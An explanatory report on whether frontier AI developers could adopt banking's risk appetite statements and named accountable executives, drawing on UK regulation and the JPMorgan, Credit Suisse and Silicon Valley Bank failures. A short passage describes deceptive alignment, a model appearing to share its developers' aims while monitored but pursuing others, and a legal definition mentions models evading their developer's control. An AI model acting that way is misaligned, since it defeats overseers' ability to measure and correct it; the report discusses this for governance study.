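# Risk Appetite Statements and Named Accountable Executives for Frontier AI Developers

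## What are a risk appetite and an accountable executive?

A risk appetite is the kind and total amount of risk that an organisation decides in advance it is willing to take. An accountable executive is a named senior person who must answer for one area of an organisation's work, including when something in that area goes wrong. Banks use both. A bank's board approves a written risk appetite statement, and its managers turn the statement into limits on what each part of the bank may do. UK rules require the bank to name a senior manager who answers for each important area.

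Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also take risks, some of which could affect very large numbers of people who have no connection with the company. Two tools from banking, the risk appetite statement and the named accountable executive, might help to control those risks. Bankers and their regulators use these terms more precisely than most people do.

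### The vocabulary of risk appetite

The standard definitions come from *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 governments. After the 2008 crisis, the Board wanted closer supervision of the largest banks. In 2011 it found that few banks had a risk appetite framework that they or their supervisors could act on and measure. People also used the same terms differently across countries, and sometimes within one bank.

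Risk capacity is the most risk a bank could take on with its current resources without breaking its regulator's rules on capital and ready cash or failing in its duties to depositors, shareholders and others. Risk appetite is the amount and types of risk the bank is willing to take within that capacity. A bank has to estimate its capacity but chooses its appetite, and a cautious board will set the appetite well below capacity. Risk limits then divide the total appetite among business lines and types of risk, in quantities that somebody can check. The Financial Stability Board calls the risk a bank is actually carrying at a given moment its "risk profile".

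Risk tolerance is also a useful term, although the Financial Stability Board avoids it for simplicity. It means the maximum acceptable level of one particular risk. It is close to what Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call a risk threshold, which pairs a likelihood with a severity of harm. In their example from American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

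A hypothetical small bank shows how the terms fit together. It has £1 billion of capital, and its regulator requires it to keep at least £600 million.

| Term | In the example bank |
|---|---|
| Risk capacity | It can lose £400 million before it breaches the regulator's minimum. |
| Risk appetite | The board will accept a loss of up to £200 million in a once-in-a-century recession. |
| Risk tolerance | In any one year, the chance of losing more than £100 million on commercial property loans must be no higher than 1 in 100. |
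| Risk limit | The property desk may have up to £500 million of loans outstanding. Above that it must stop lending and report to the chief risk officer. |
| Actual exposure | The desk has £460 million of loans outstanding today. |

The £500 million limit rests on an estimate. The bank's analysts have studied past recessions and expect one of that severity to wipe out a fifth of the value of property loans. A fifth of £500 million is £100 million, the share of the total appetite that the board has allotted to property. If the true loss were two fifths, a desk that had lent the full £500 million would have stayed within its limit but would lose £200 million, which is all the board was prepared to lose across the whole bank.

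The Financial Stability Board says a risk appetite statement should also cover risks that are harder to quantify, such as reputational damage, misconduct and money laundering. The bank explains in words why it takes or avoids these risks, and it must still find an indicator it can monitor, even if that is only a structured judgement.

The chief executive, the finance chief and the chief risk officer (who oversees how the bank measures and controls risk) draft the statement and translate it into limits, and the board of directors approves it. Some boards only "receive" or "note" a statement that senior management has already approved. The Financial Stability Board observed that these boards tend to understand the statement less well, and it advised supervisors to read the minutes for signs that the board accepted the statement without scrutinizing it.

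A company has to do all this before it starts taking risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard practice in risk management, which is to set the criteria for acceptable risk at the planning stage, then identify risks, analyse them and compare the results with the criteria. The reason for this order, according to Koessler and colleagues, is that a company that already wants to go ahead has a strong incentive to decide that any risk it has discovered is acceptable. They concede that setting the limit in advance gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate of the risk instead.

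### Why regulators wanted a name

The case for accountable executives also came out of the 2008 crisis. At its peak, the rescue of British banks had taken £133 billion of taxpayers' cash, more than £2,000 for every person in the country, yet regulators had disciplined very few of the people in charge. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards' *Changing banking for good* (2013) concluded that top bankers had escaped blame "by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The older rules required regulators to approve people before they took up certain posts, but this had not helped because in practice nobody held a clearly defined responsibility.

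A regulator can show that a bank failed and still be unable to show who was responsible. Suppose the property desk in the example bank had gone far over its limit. The head of the desk might truthfully say that a credit committee approved the loans. The committee might truthfully say that it relied on the risk department's figures, and the risk department that it had sent somebody a warning, which the chief executive never saw.

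The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wrote that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". It recommended that banks assign each key responsibility to a specific person, who would know about it and formally accept it. The Commission intended this to improve the day-to-day running of banks and to give the regulator a sound basis for acting against an individual if something went badly wrong. Boards and committees could still make decisions, and executives could still delegate tasks, but the named person would remain responsible.

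The Bank of England (2013) accepted this as the basis of the new rules, and noted that the commission had not asked for strict liability, meaning punishment for any failure regardless of fault. The test is whether the person took reasonable steps, meaning those a competent person in that post would have taken to prevent the breach. The resulting Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) has applied to UK banks since March 2016, according to *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) by the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. UK rules use the term "senior manager"; "accountable executive" is a more general name for the same idea.

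### Frontier AI developers and their safety frameworks

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Koessler and colleagues warn that computing power is a very imperfect guide to how dangerous a model is. For most purposes, it is better to think of the frontier in terms of what models can do.

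Many of these companies have published a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve such companies by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The earliest framework was Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. It defined levels of model ability, matched each level with safeguards, and committed Anthropic to pausing if the safeguards were not ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. Publishing a framework was voluntary at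 first but is now a legal duty for large frontier developers in California.

Most frameworks rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards, whatever the estimated probability of harm. One threshold in the 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, as METR quotes it, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If tests show a model can do this, the company must strengthen its safeguards. The threshold includes no estimate of how many such people would try, how often they would succeed, or how many others would die.

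A risk appetite would have to state how much risk a company is willing to accept. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a model's ability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom asked how likely that harm was. A bank that worked this way would add checks each time it entered a risky line of lending without deciding how much it was prepared to lose.

A second difference from banking is who bears the losses. When loans go bad, the bank's own capital takes the first loss, so that capital is a natural measure of its risk capacity. Koessler and colleagues distinguish business risks of this sort from societal risks, such as deaths and economic damage among the public, which matter most in frontier AI. A developer's balance sheet can't be used to determine how many people's lives it may put at risk. A meaningful measure of its risk capacity has to be based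 on its obligations to other people. The Financial Stability Board's definition includes such obligations, though it was written chiefly with depositors and investors in mind.

Some of the societal risk comes from misuse, where a person with bad intentions gets help from a model. Risk can also come from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways its developers did not intend. Fewer frameworks cover misalignment. In METR's survey, Google DeepMind covered it by name and Naver and xAI covered loss of control, while most of the others concentrated on weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. METR also describes deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while they are monitoring it but secretly pursues different ones. This makes a measurable limit harder to set for misalignment than for property lending, because a model, unlike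 a loan, may behave better when it is being checked.

### How large is a catastrophe?

People use "catastrophic" for harms of very different sizes, and the legal threshold is the lowest. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. New York has adopted the same definition, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier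 AI Models*. California's definition sets a threshold for severity but none for probability, so it is unclear whether a one-in-a-thousand chance counts as "material".

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a higher bar, defining "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI (2026) still treats the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Human extinction, the most extreme case, would mean about eight billion deaths, which is 160 million times as many as 50.

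A usable risk appetite statement needs a separate tolerance for each level of harm, rather than a single figure for "catastrophic risk". A probability that looks strict for the least severe harms in this range can be reckless for the most severe. For example, a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of an event that kills 50 people has an expected toll (the probability multiplied by the number of deaths) of 0.005 deaths a year, or one death every two centuries. The same annual risk of extinction has an expected toll of 800,000 deaths a year, not counting the loss of everyone who might have lived later.

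There is also less evidence for estimating the most severe risks. Industrial accidents and cyberattacks have caused losses around the legal floor often enough for an analyst to start from past frequencies, even if AI changes them, but there is no such record for human extinction caused by technology. Nobody would be left to punish the executive in charge after extinction, whereas courts and regulators can still question that executive after an incident that kills 60 people. For risks as severe as extinction, accountability can work only if it covers conduct before the harm, such as skipping a test or ignoring a warning.

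### Four questions

Whether frontier AI developers could take over the banks' tools is really several questions, and they may have different answers for different sizes of catastrophe:

1. Can anyone write a limit on catastrophic AI risk that is definite enough for a company to breach?
2. Can the developer, or somebody checking on it, measure whether it is inside the limit?
3. Can a company or a law make one person answerable for keeping it there?
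4. Would any of this change what developers do?

For the property desk, the first two questions are hardly worth asking separately, because the limit is a sum of money and the bank's ledger shows how much the desk has lent. For AI, they need to be asked separately. A board could easily write down that its models must carry less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing thousands of people, but it would have no ledger to check whether that was true.

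The third question does not depend entirely on the second. The UK standard concerns the steps a manager took, and an outsider can check whether an executive ran the promised tests and gave the board the results, even if the risk itself cannot be measured. Naming an executive might therefore be worthwhile without a reliable estimate of the risk, although that person would then be accountable for the quality of the process and not for the level of risk.

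Answering the fourth question requires evidence of how the company behaves, since a company can have the statement, the limits and the named executive without changing how it operates. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found something like this in the banks it examined. It used the phrase "Potemkin villages" for arrangements that only appeared to provide control and oversight.

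## Do banks' stated risk limits hold?

Several people handle a bank's risk appetite before it reaches the trader who has to stay within it, and each makes estimates. In three well-documented failures, staff responded to a broken limit by changing or dismissing one of those estimates.

### From the board's statement to a desk's limit

Once the board has approved the bank's risk appetite, senior managers choose how to measure each business line's share, and the head of each business divides that share among the desks. A risk department independent of the traders then compares each desk's position with its limit, usually every day. If a desk exceeds its limit, the risk staff tell the head of the business and the chief risk officer, and the desk must cut its position or get a temporary exception from someone authorized to grant it. Large or lasting breaches should go to the board.

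A cap in pounds, like the property desk's, would not work for a trading desk, because £100 million of government bonds that mature next month is much safer than £100 million of shares in small mining companies. Banks therefore use value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely over a given period, if markets behave as the bank's model assumes. A desk with a one-day 99% VaR of £3 million should lose more than £3 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. VaR does not measure how much more the desk could lose on those days.

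The board of the small bank in the previous section will accept a loss of up to £200 million in a once-in-a-century recession. Suppose the bank allots £30 million of this to a desk that trades shares. Its analysts expect that in a crisis the desk would need ten trading days to sell everything, and that prices would swing three times as much as usual. If each day's price change is independent of the one before, losses over ten days are √10, or about 3.2, times as large as losses over one day. The analysts divide £30 million by 3 and then by 3.2, which gives £3.1 million, and set the desk's one-day VaR limit at £3 million.

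The desk holds £100 million of shares, and the standard deviation of their daily price changes is 1.2%. On a bell curve, a fall of more than 2.33 standard deviations happens on one day in 100, so the desk's VaR is £100 million × 1.2% × 2.33, or £2.8 million, just inside its limit.

Suppose an analyst decides that a calmer period of market history is a better guide and lowers the 1.2% to 0.6%. The VaR drops to £1.4 million, although the desk has not sold any shares. The desk could double its holdings and still be within the limit. The board's £30 million figure would be unchanged, but the desk could then lose about twice that in a crisis without anyone having needed the board's approval.

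### JPMorgan and the London Whale

Something very similar happened at JPMorgan in 2012. Its chief investment office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, ran a London portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether companies default on their debts. One trader's positions were so large that people in the market called him the London Whale. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year. In *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012.

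In January the portfolio pushed the entire bank's VaR above its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million while the investment office waited for approval of a new VaR model. The new model took effect at the end of the month and cut the office's VaR from $132 million to $66 million. That ended the breach, and the traders kept buying. The portfolio grew from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

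JPMorgan's task force (2013) found that an analyst in the investment office had built the model as a set of spreadsheets, and that staff copied data into them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers by mistake instead of their average, which probably halved the volatility the model used. A separate team at the bank reviewed and approved the model without catching the error. The task force found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had hurried the reviewers. In May the bank went back to the old model and corrected its published average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

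The bank also had a much better estimate from another model, which projected losses over a whole year. In February that model showed that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion. The investment office, which was in breach and had built one of the measures of its own risk, was free to dismiss this estimate, and one of its senior risk managers called it "garbage".

### Credit Suisse and Archegos

Archegos managed the fortune of one investor, Bill Hwang. Credit Suisse let it bet on shares through swaps, contracts under which Archegos gained or lost money as if it owned the shares. Archegos had to hand over only a fraction of the shares' value as collateral, called margin. If it could not pay, Credit Suisse would bear any losses the margin did not cover. In March 2021 Archegos defaulted, and the bank lost about $5.5 billion. Four directors investigated with the help of an outside law firm, and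 their findings appear in Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021).

For months, Archegos far exceeded both of the limits the bank had set for it. One limit was on potential exposure, an estimate of the most the bank could lose if Archegos defaulted, leaving out the worst 5% of cases. The other was on the loss in a hypothetical market crash.

| Date | Measure | Result | Limit | What the bank did |
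|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Potential exposure | Over $200 million | $20 million | The business replied that it was comfortable with the margin. |
| July 2020 | Severe crash scenario | $828 million | $250 million | Staff discussed a new margin model, then let the matter drop. |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure | Just under $530 million | $20 million | Staff doubted the figure and discounted it. |
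| September 2020 | Milder "Bad Week" scenario | Nearly $500 million | $250 million | An oversight committee discussed Archegos but set no deadline. |
| February 2021 | Both | Still over both limits | $20 million and $250 million | Risk managers raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million. |

The business side asked for the milder scenario, arguing that Archegos held shares in large companies, which are easy to sell, and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The risk department agreed. The staff who doubted the potential exposure figures had reason to, because the bank had changed how it calculated them in January 2020, but they kept using the limit instead of replacing it with one they trusted. The credit risk department raised the limits in 2021 just after downgrading Archegos's credit rating. Under the bank's own guidance, a fund with the new rating should have had a potential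 exposure limit of no more than $10 million.

The unit that set margins was part of the business, and its head had moved there from a sales job that included looking after Archegos. In February 2021, software engineers told him that applying the rules for Archegos's other trades to its swaps would require another $3 billion of margin. The investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure on to the risk department. He asked an analyst for gentler rules, which would have required about $1.3 billion. The oversight committee then decided that if Archegos would not agree to new rules, the bank should ask for $250 million. Archegos ignored the proposal. Between March 11 and 19, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion of margin it held above the required amount.

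Some people objected, including a credit analyst who warned in 2020 that the margin unit was short of staff and that nobody left in it would stand up to the salespeople. But the warnings went no further than the oversight committee, which then went nearly six months without discussing Archegos. The head of the investment bank and the group's chief risk officer could not remember hearing of Archegos before the evening of March 24, two days before the default. Thomas Gottstein, the bank's chief executive, told reporters that "Archegos was discussed, but it was not escalated," according to Fortune (2021).

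The bank had set up that committee because the hedge fund Malachite had defaulted in March 2020, costing the bank $214 million. The bank's models had put its maximum exposure to Malachite at $7 million, according to BloombergQuint's *Credit Suisse Ignored Lesson From Hedge-Fund Hit Before Archegos*. So when Archegos broke its limits, senior staff had recent evidence that the models could understate the bank's exposure by a factor of 30.

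The directors concluded that the bank's controls were adequately designed and that its systems had detected the risk. They blamed the failure on the people who received the warnings and on a culture in which staff avoided difficult conversations with a valued client. A written framework alone can do little about that. On the day the Financial Stability Board published its risk appetite principles in 2013, it also published draft guidance to help supervisors assess a bank's risk culture.

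### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies, which could withdraw them at any time, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. After the bank failed, its supervisor, the Federal Reserve, found in a review that the bank had broken its own long-term limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022, with rates rising, the bank dealt with a breach by changing its assumption about how long depositors would leave their money in the bank.

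This works because a bank gains from a low-interest, long-lasting deposit when rates go up. Suppose a bank has $100 of bonds that lose $5 when rates rise by one percentage point. If the bank assumes that depositors will stay for about a year, the deposits offset about $1 of that loss, and the measured loss is about $4. If it assumes that they will stay for four years, the deposits offset about $4, and the measured loss is only about $1, even though the bonds are the same. The Federal Reserve's reviewers called the new assumptions counterintuitive, with good reason, because depositors usually have more incentive to move their money when they can earn higher rates elsewhere.

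Over the same period, the bank got rid of hedges that would have paid out as rates rose. The Federal Reserve found that the bank also failed its own internal tests of whether it would have enough cash in a crisis, and that its managers did not give the full board adequate information about its risks. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) also blamed managers for putting growth ahead of controls. In March 2023 the bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank the day after that.

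An outside check on a bank's risk measurements is much less useful if the supervisor is slow to object, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. An internal Federal Reserve report for the last quarter of 2021 mentioned that the bank had breached its limits on how far a change in interest rates could reduce the value of its equity. Supervisors did not issue a formal finding on the bank's interest-rate modelling until November 15, 2022, less than four months before it failed. When it failed, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, most of them on other subjects, such as computer security. Supervisors told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

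### Estimating a one-in-a-thousand-year loss

All three banks were measuring risks on which they had plenty of data, because share prices and interest rates change every day. Banks have also tried to quantify the risk of much rarer events, which is the closest precedent in banking for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Operational risk is the risk of loss from causes such as fraud, failed computer systems, human error and lawsuits. In 2001 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets common standards for banks around the world, was deciding how to make banks hold capital against it. The field was new, and prescribing one method would have meant favoring it over several competitors, according to *Adios AMA*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net. The Committee's "advanced measurement approach" largely left the choice to the more sophisticated banks. They could use their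 own models, as long as these produced enough capital to cover operational losses in 99.9% of years, or all but one year in a thousand.

A typical model estimated how often losses happened and how large they were, then simulated many thousands of years and took the loss exceeded in only one year in a thousand. The rules required five years of a bank's own loss records, or three when the bank first adopted the method. Banks supplemented these records with losses at other banks and scenarios from their own experts.

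Five years of records have only a 0.5% chance of including a one-in-a-thousand-year event. A bank would need about 3,000 years of records to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The bank's model therefore has to extrapolate from ordinary losses to extreme ones, and its estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve the analyst fits to the data.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a bank suffers ten losses a year of more than £1 million, and that the chance of one of these exceeding £*x* million is 1/*x*^α, where α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The bank would suffer 10,000 such losses in a thousand years, so the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years loss is the *x* at which *x*^α = 10,000. If α is 1.5, that loss is £464 million.

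But the bank has to estimate α from its records. With 50 losses over five years, an estimate of 1.5 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.08 to 1.92. The once-in-a-thousand-years loss is about £120 million at the top of that interval and about £4.9 billion at the bottom. The same records are therefore compatible with figures that differ by a factor of about 40, even if the analyst has chosen the right type of curve and the next thousand years resemble the last five.

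A bank can usually earn a higher return on its capital by holding less of it, so banks had a reason to prefer models that gave low figures. A supervisor could ask for a different model but couldn't prove the bank's figure wrong, because finding out would have taken too long. By 2015 the debate was nearly over. *Basel Committee to consult on scrapping op risk modelling*, also on Risk.net, quotes Bill Coen, then the Basel Committee's secretary general, as saying that views on the method "largely converge in the same direction". In 2016 the Committee proposed withdrawing the method, and in 2017 it made the decision final. Its reasons were that the models were too complex and that banks' practices varied too much for anyone to compare the results.

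The replacement is a formula based on a bank's income and its past losses. The version US regulators proposed used income from the past three years and losses from the past ten, according to FedFin's *Operational Risk-Based Capital Standards*. At the time, the largest US banks were still using the old method. The formula is easy to check and hard to manipulate, but it's crude, because a bank that greatly improves its controls gets no credit until its record of losses improves, which can take years. Banks complained that they would have less reason to invest in modelling, and that this would make the world riskier.

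Banks still kept the models for Pillar 2, in which a supervisor looks at a bank's particular risks and may ask it to hold extra capital, according to *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA*. This seems sensible, because a model of rare losses can show where a bank is most vulnerable and how much its estimate depends on each assumption, even when the final figure is too uncertain to use as a limit. Banks could at least extrapolate from thousands of smaller losses, far more than a frontier AI developer would have for a catastrophe that kills millions.

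### Banks with stronger risk departments

The cases above come from official inquiries, which only look into failures, so they can't show how often limits work. Finding that out requires comparing many banks, including those that did well.

In the best-known comparison, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli built an index of how strong and independent the risk department was at large US banks. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive, how their pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Ellul and Yerramilli collected the data by hand, and an early version of the study covered the 74 largest listed bank holding companies (the parent companies that own banks).

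The banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during the crisis years. Over the longer period from 1995 to 2010, a bank with a higher score in one year also tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on its assets in the next.

A cautious board might both appoint a powerful chief risk officer and avoid dangerous loans, and the officer would then get credit for the board's caution. In the early version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli controlled for size, profitability, corporate governance and the chief executive's pay incentives. They also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks, and allowed for the possibility that a bank's past risk had shaped its risk controls. Their result held, but these methods cannot fully rule out that something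 else changed at the same time, such as a new chief executive who both strengthened the risk department and cut back on risky lending.

The study measured tail risk as the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. That is about a dozen days, so these losses are far more common than a one-in-a-thousand-year event, although the crisis results do cover a rare and severe shock. The study's index measured the standing of the risk staff, not whether the bank had a written risk appetite or kept to it.

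*Risk governance*, a study in Cranfield University's online archive, comes closer to answering that question. It covers US bank holding companies after regulators had pressed them to raise their standards, and found that board-level risk appetite practices were strongly associated with both performance and tail risk. The banks that adopted these practices performed significantly better. This too is a correlation, and well-run banks may have been quicker to do what their regulators wanted.

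### When limits held

Credit Suisse set margin for Archegos in two ways. When Archegos bought shares with money borrowed from the bank, the required margin rose automatically as its holdings became riskier. On swaps, the bank fixed the margin in dollars at the start, and somebody had to decide to ask for more. In September 2020, margin averaged 15% on the share purchases and 5.9% on the swaps. The bank had the right to raise the swap margin at three days' notice but never used that right, for fear of losing the client.

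In 2017 the automatic rule required extra margin because too many of Archegos's bets pointed in the same direction, but the bank dropped that part of the rule when Archegos objected. Archegos also moved more and more of its bets into the swaps because they were cheaper. A limit of this kind has to cover every way of taking the same risk, and the business unit that earns money from the client should not be able to waive it.

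For a limit to hold, someone other than the people it restrains must also control how the risk is measured. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank left their limits unchanged, or nearly so, but changed how they measured risk against them. A bank can guard against this by requiring independent approval for any change to a model or assumption, and by running the old model alongside the new one for a time. It can be especially strict about changes that would end a breach. JPMorgan had independent reviewers and the measurement still changed, so approval is useful only if reviewers have the time to examine a change and the authority to refuse it.

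Credit Suisse's risk department was formally independent of the business but still gave way to it, which fits Ellul and Yerramilli's emphasis on seniority and pay. A junior analyst who is right about a client is in a weak position against the head of a profitable desk. It would have helped if any breach lasting more than, say, two weeks had gone automatically to the group's chief risk officer, even if no one on a committee thought it worth mentioning.

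## How does the UK regime make a named banker answerable?

Two of Credit Suisse's most senior executives could not remember hearing of Archegos until just before it defaulted. Parliament designed the SMCR to make ignorance of a problem a weak defence. Under the regime, a regulator can ask what the responsible manager did to find out about the problem, as well as what they did once they knew.

Two regulators run the regime, and banks answer to both. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) oversees financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

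### Approval and written responsibilities

A bank needs the regulators' approval to appoint a chief risk officer. The post is one of the regime's "senior management functions", along with the chief executive, the finance chief, the head of operations, and the non-executive directors who chair the board and its main committees. Before applying, the bank must satisfy itself that its candidate is "fit and proper", meaning honest, competent and suitably qualified.

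In the year to September 2020, the Prudential Regulation Authority received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146. It interviewed about 5% of candidates. It had never formally rejected anyone, but firms withdrew 98 applications that year. Some of these were probably refusals in practice, since a firm that expects a rejection can withdraw its application before the decision.

The application includes a statement of responsibilities, which lists what the person will answer for. Some duties come with the post. A finance chief, for example, always manages the bank's financial resources and reports on them to the board. The regulators also publish a list of responsibilities that every bank has to divide among its senior managers, including those for its culture, whistleblowing arrangements and use of outside suppliers. The bank also draws up a management responsibilities map, which shows who reports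 to whom and who is responsible for what across the whole firm. Supervisors can check the map for duties that nobody holds, or that two people each think the other is handling.

Supervisors use these documents long before anyone is in trouble. When the PRA writes to a bank about a serious risk, it increasingly asks the bank to name the senior manager who will deal with it. Sam Woods, then head of the PRA, said in 2018 that supervisors would ask "which senior manager is on the hook" for each priority.

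### Rules for other staff, and for pay

Conduct rules require nearly everyone who works at a bank to act with integrity, work with due skill, care and diligence, and be open and cooperative with regulators. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to keep their part of the business under control and within the law, take care over what they delegate and to whom, and tell the regulators anything the regulators would reasonably expect to hear.

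Some staff below the top level, such as traders and people who sell to customers, can still do a lot of damage. The bank certifies each year that each of them is fit and proper, and regulators do not approve them individually. Before 2016, regulators had to approve far more people, which the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards thought distracted them from those who made the important decisions. A bank that hires a senior manager or a certified employee must get references covering the past six years, so that someone with a bad record can't hide it by moving to a competitor.

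The rules on bankers' pay are older than the SMCR and separate from it. A bank has to delay paying part of the bonus of anyone who can materially affect its risks, and pay a substantial part of the bonus in shares or similar instruments. If something goes wrong, the bank can cancel bonuses it has not yet paid (malus) or demand the return of those it has paid (clawback).

### What the regulator has to prove

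The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* lets a regulator discipline a senior manager who breaks a conduct rule or who is knowingly involved in the bank's breach of a legal requirement. It also contains the duty of responsibility, which is the part of the regime aimed at executives who say they did not know. To win a case under this duty, the regulator has to show that:

1. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
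2. the person was a senior manager of the bank at the time;
3. the person was responsible for managing the activities in which the breach occurred; and
4. the person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

This requires that the bank broke a rule, but not that anybody lost money. Exceeding an internal risk limit is not in itself against the law. For a breach of the conduct rules, however, the regulator does not have to show that the bank did anything unlawful.

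The version of the duty that Parliament passed in 2013 put the burden of proof on the banker. If the bank broke a rule in a senior manager's area, the manager was guilty of misconduct unless they could satisfy the regulator that they had taken reasonable steps. The *Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016* replaced this rule with the fourth item in the list above. The change took effect on May 10, 2016, the day the duty came fully into force, so no banker had to defend a case under the reversed burden.

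The burden of proof matters most when there is little evidence. Suppose a manager remembers raising a problem by phone but nobody kept a record of the call. The manager would probably have lost under the original rule, which reversed the burden, but now the regulator probably would. A good argument for the reversed burden is that senior managers know what they did and control most of the records. The argument against it is that a regulator could punish people without showing that they had done anything wrong, which might also deter careful people from taking the job.

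If the regulator proves its case, it can fine the person any amount it considers appropriate, publish a statement of their misconduct, suspend their approval for up to two years, or attach conditions to that approval. It also has a separate power to ban people it considers unfit from working in the industry.

### One failure, from the breach to the decision

The property desk from the first section is allowed no more than £500 million of outstanding loans. Suppose it passes this limit in January and reaches £750 million by June. The chief risk officer's statement of responsibilities includes monitoring the bank's limits and reporting breaches to the board. She sees the breach in every monthly report from February onward and twice asks the head of lending to deal with it. Each time he replies that several large borrowers are about to repay. She doesn't check this or tell the board about the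 breach.

In July property prices collapse and the bank loses £150 million on the loans, more than the £100 million the board had allotted to property. The bank survives, and its supervisors ask for the limit reports and the responsibilities map. They use the map to identify the chief risk officer and the senior manager in charge of lending.

The investigators first establish that the bank breached a regulatory requirement. PRA rules require a bank to have effective systems for managing its risks, and the investigators conclude that a system is not effective if a large breach can last for months without the board hearing of it. The chief risk officer was a senior manager throughout, and her own statement shows that she was responsible for this area.

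What remains is whether she took reasonable steps, judged on the information available at the time. The answer depends on details that the size of the loss does not reveal:

| What the chief risk officer did | Likely result for her |
|---|---|
| She accepted the head of lending's excuse for months, as in the example. | The regulator has a strong case. |
| She never asked for reports on the limits. | The case is also strong, because a competent person would have asked. |
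| She told the board in February and pressed it to stop the lending, but it refused. | The case is weak. The regulator turns to the chief executive and the chair. |
| Her staff gave her false figures, although she had arranged independent checks. | The case is weak, unless the checks were obviously inadequate. |

If the regulator decides to go ahead, it sends her a warning notice stating the proposed fine, and she can respond. It must send this notice within six years of first having information from which it could reasonably infer misconduct. If it still decides to fine her, it sends a decision notice. She can then take the case to an independent tribunal, which can look at the evidence afresh.

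The bank can act sooner by cancelling her deferred bonus. If it does so because she broke a conduct rule, it has to tell the regulators. Her next employer in the industry will probably learn of it from her reference.

A case like this would be harder if software had approved the loans. According to Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026), the FCA's Mills Review of AI in retail finance found that responsibility usually remains clear when a bank uses AI. But it also found that as systems become more autonomous, senior managers find it harder to control them and to show that they took reasonable steps.

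### The crime of causing a bank to fail

The *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* also created a criminal offence, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. It applies to senior managers of UK banks, building societies and the largest investment firms. A prosecutor has to show that:

- the senior manager took or agreed to a decision about how the business should operate, or failed to take steps they could have taken to prevent it;
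- they knew at the time that carrying out the decision might cause the institution to fail;
- their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect of a person in their position; and
- carrying out the decision did cause the failure.

The chief risk officer in the example could not be guilty, because her bank survived. If it had failed, the prosecutor would still have had to show that she knew it might fail and that the decision to keep lending caused the failure. A bank usually fails for several reasons at once, and its executives can usually point to a fall in the market or a run by depositors. An executive who did not know of the danger is safe from this offence, but could lose a case under the duty of responsibility because of that ignorance.

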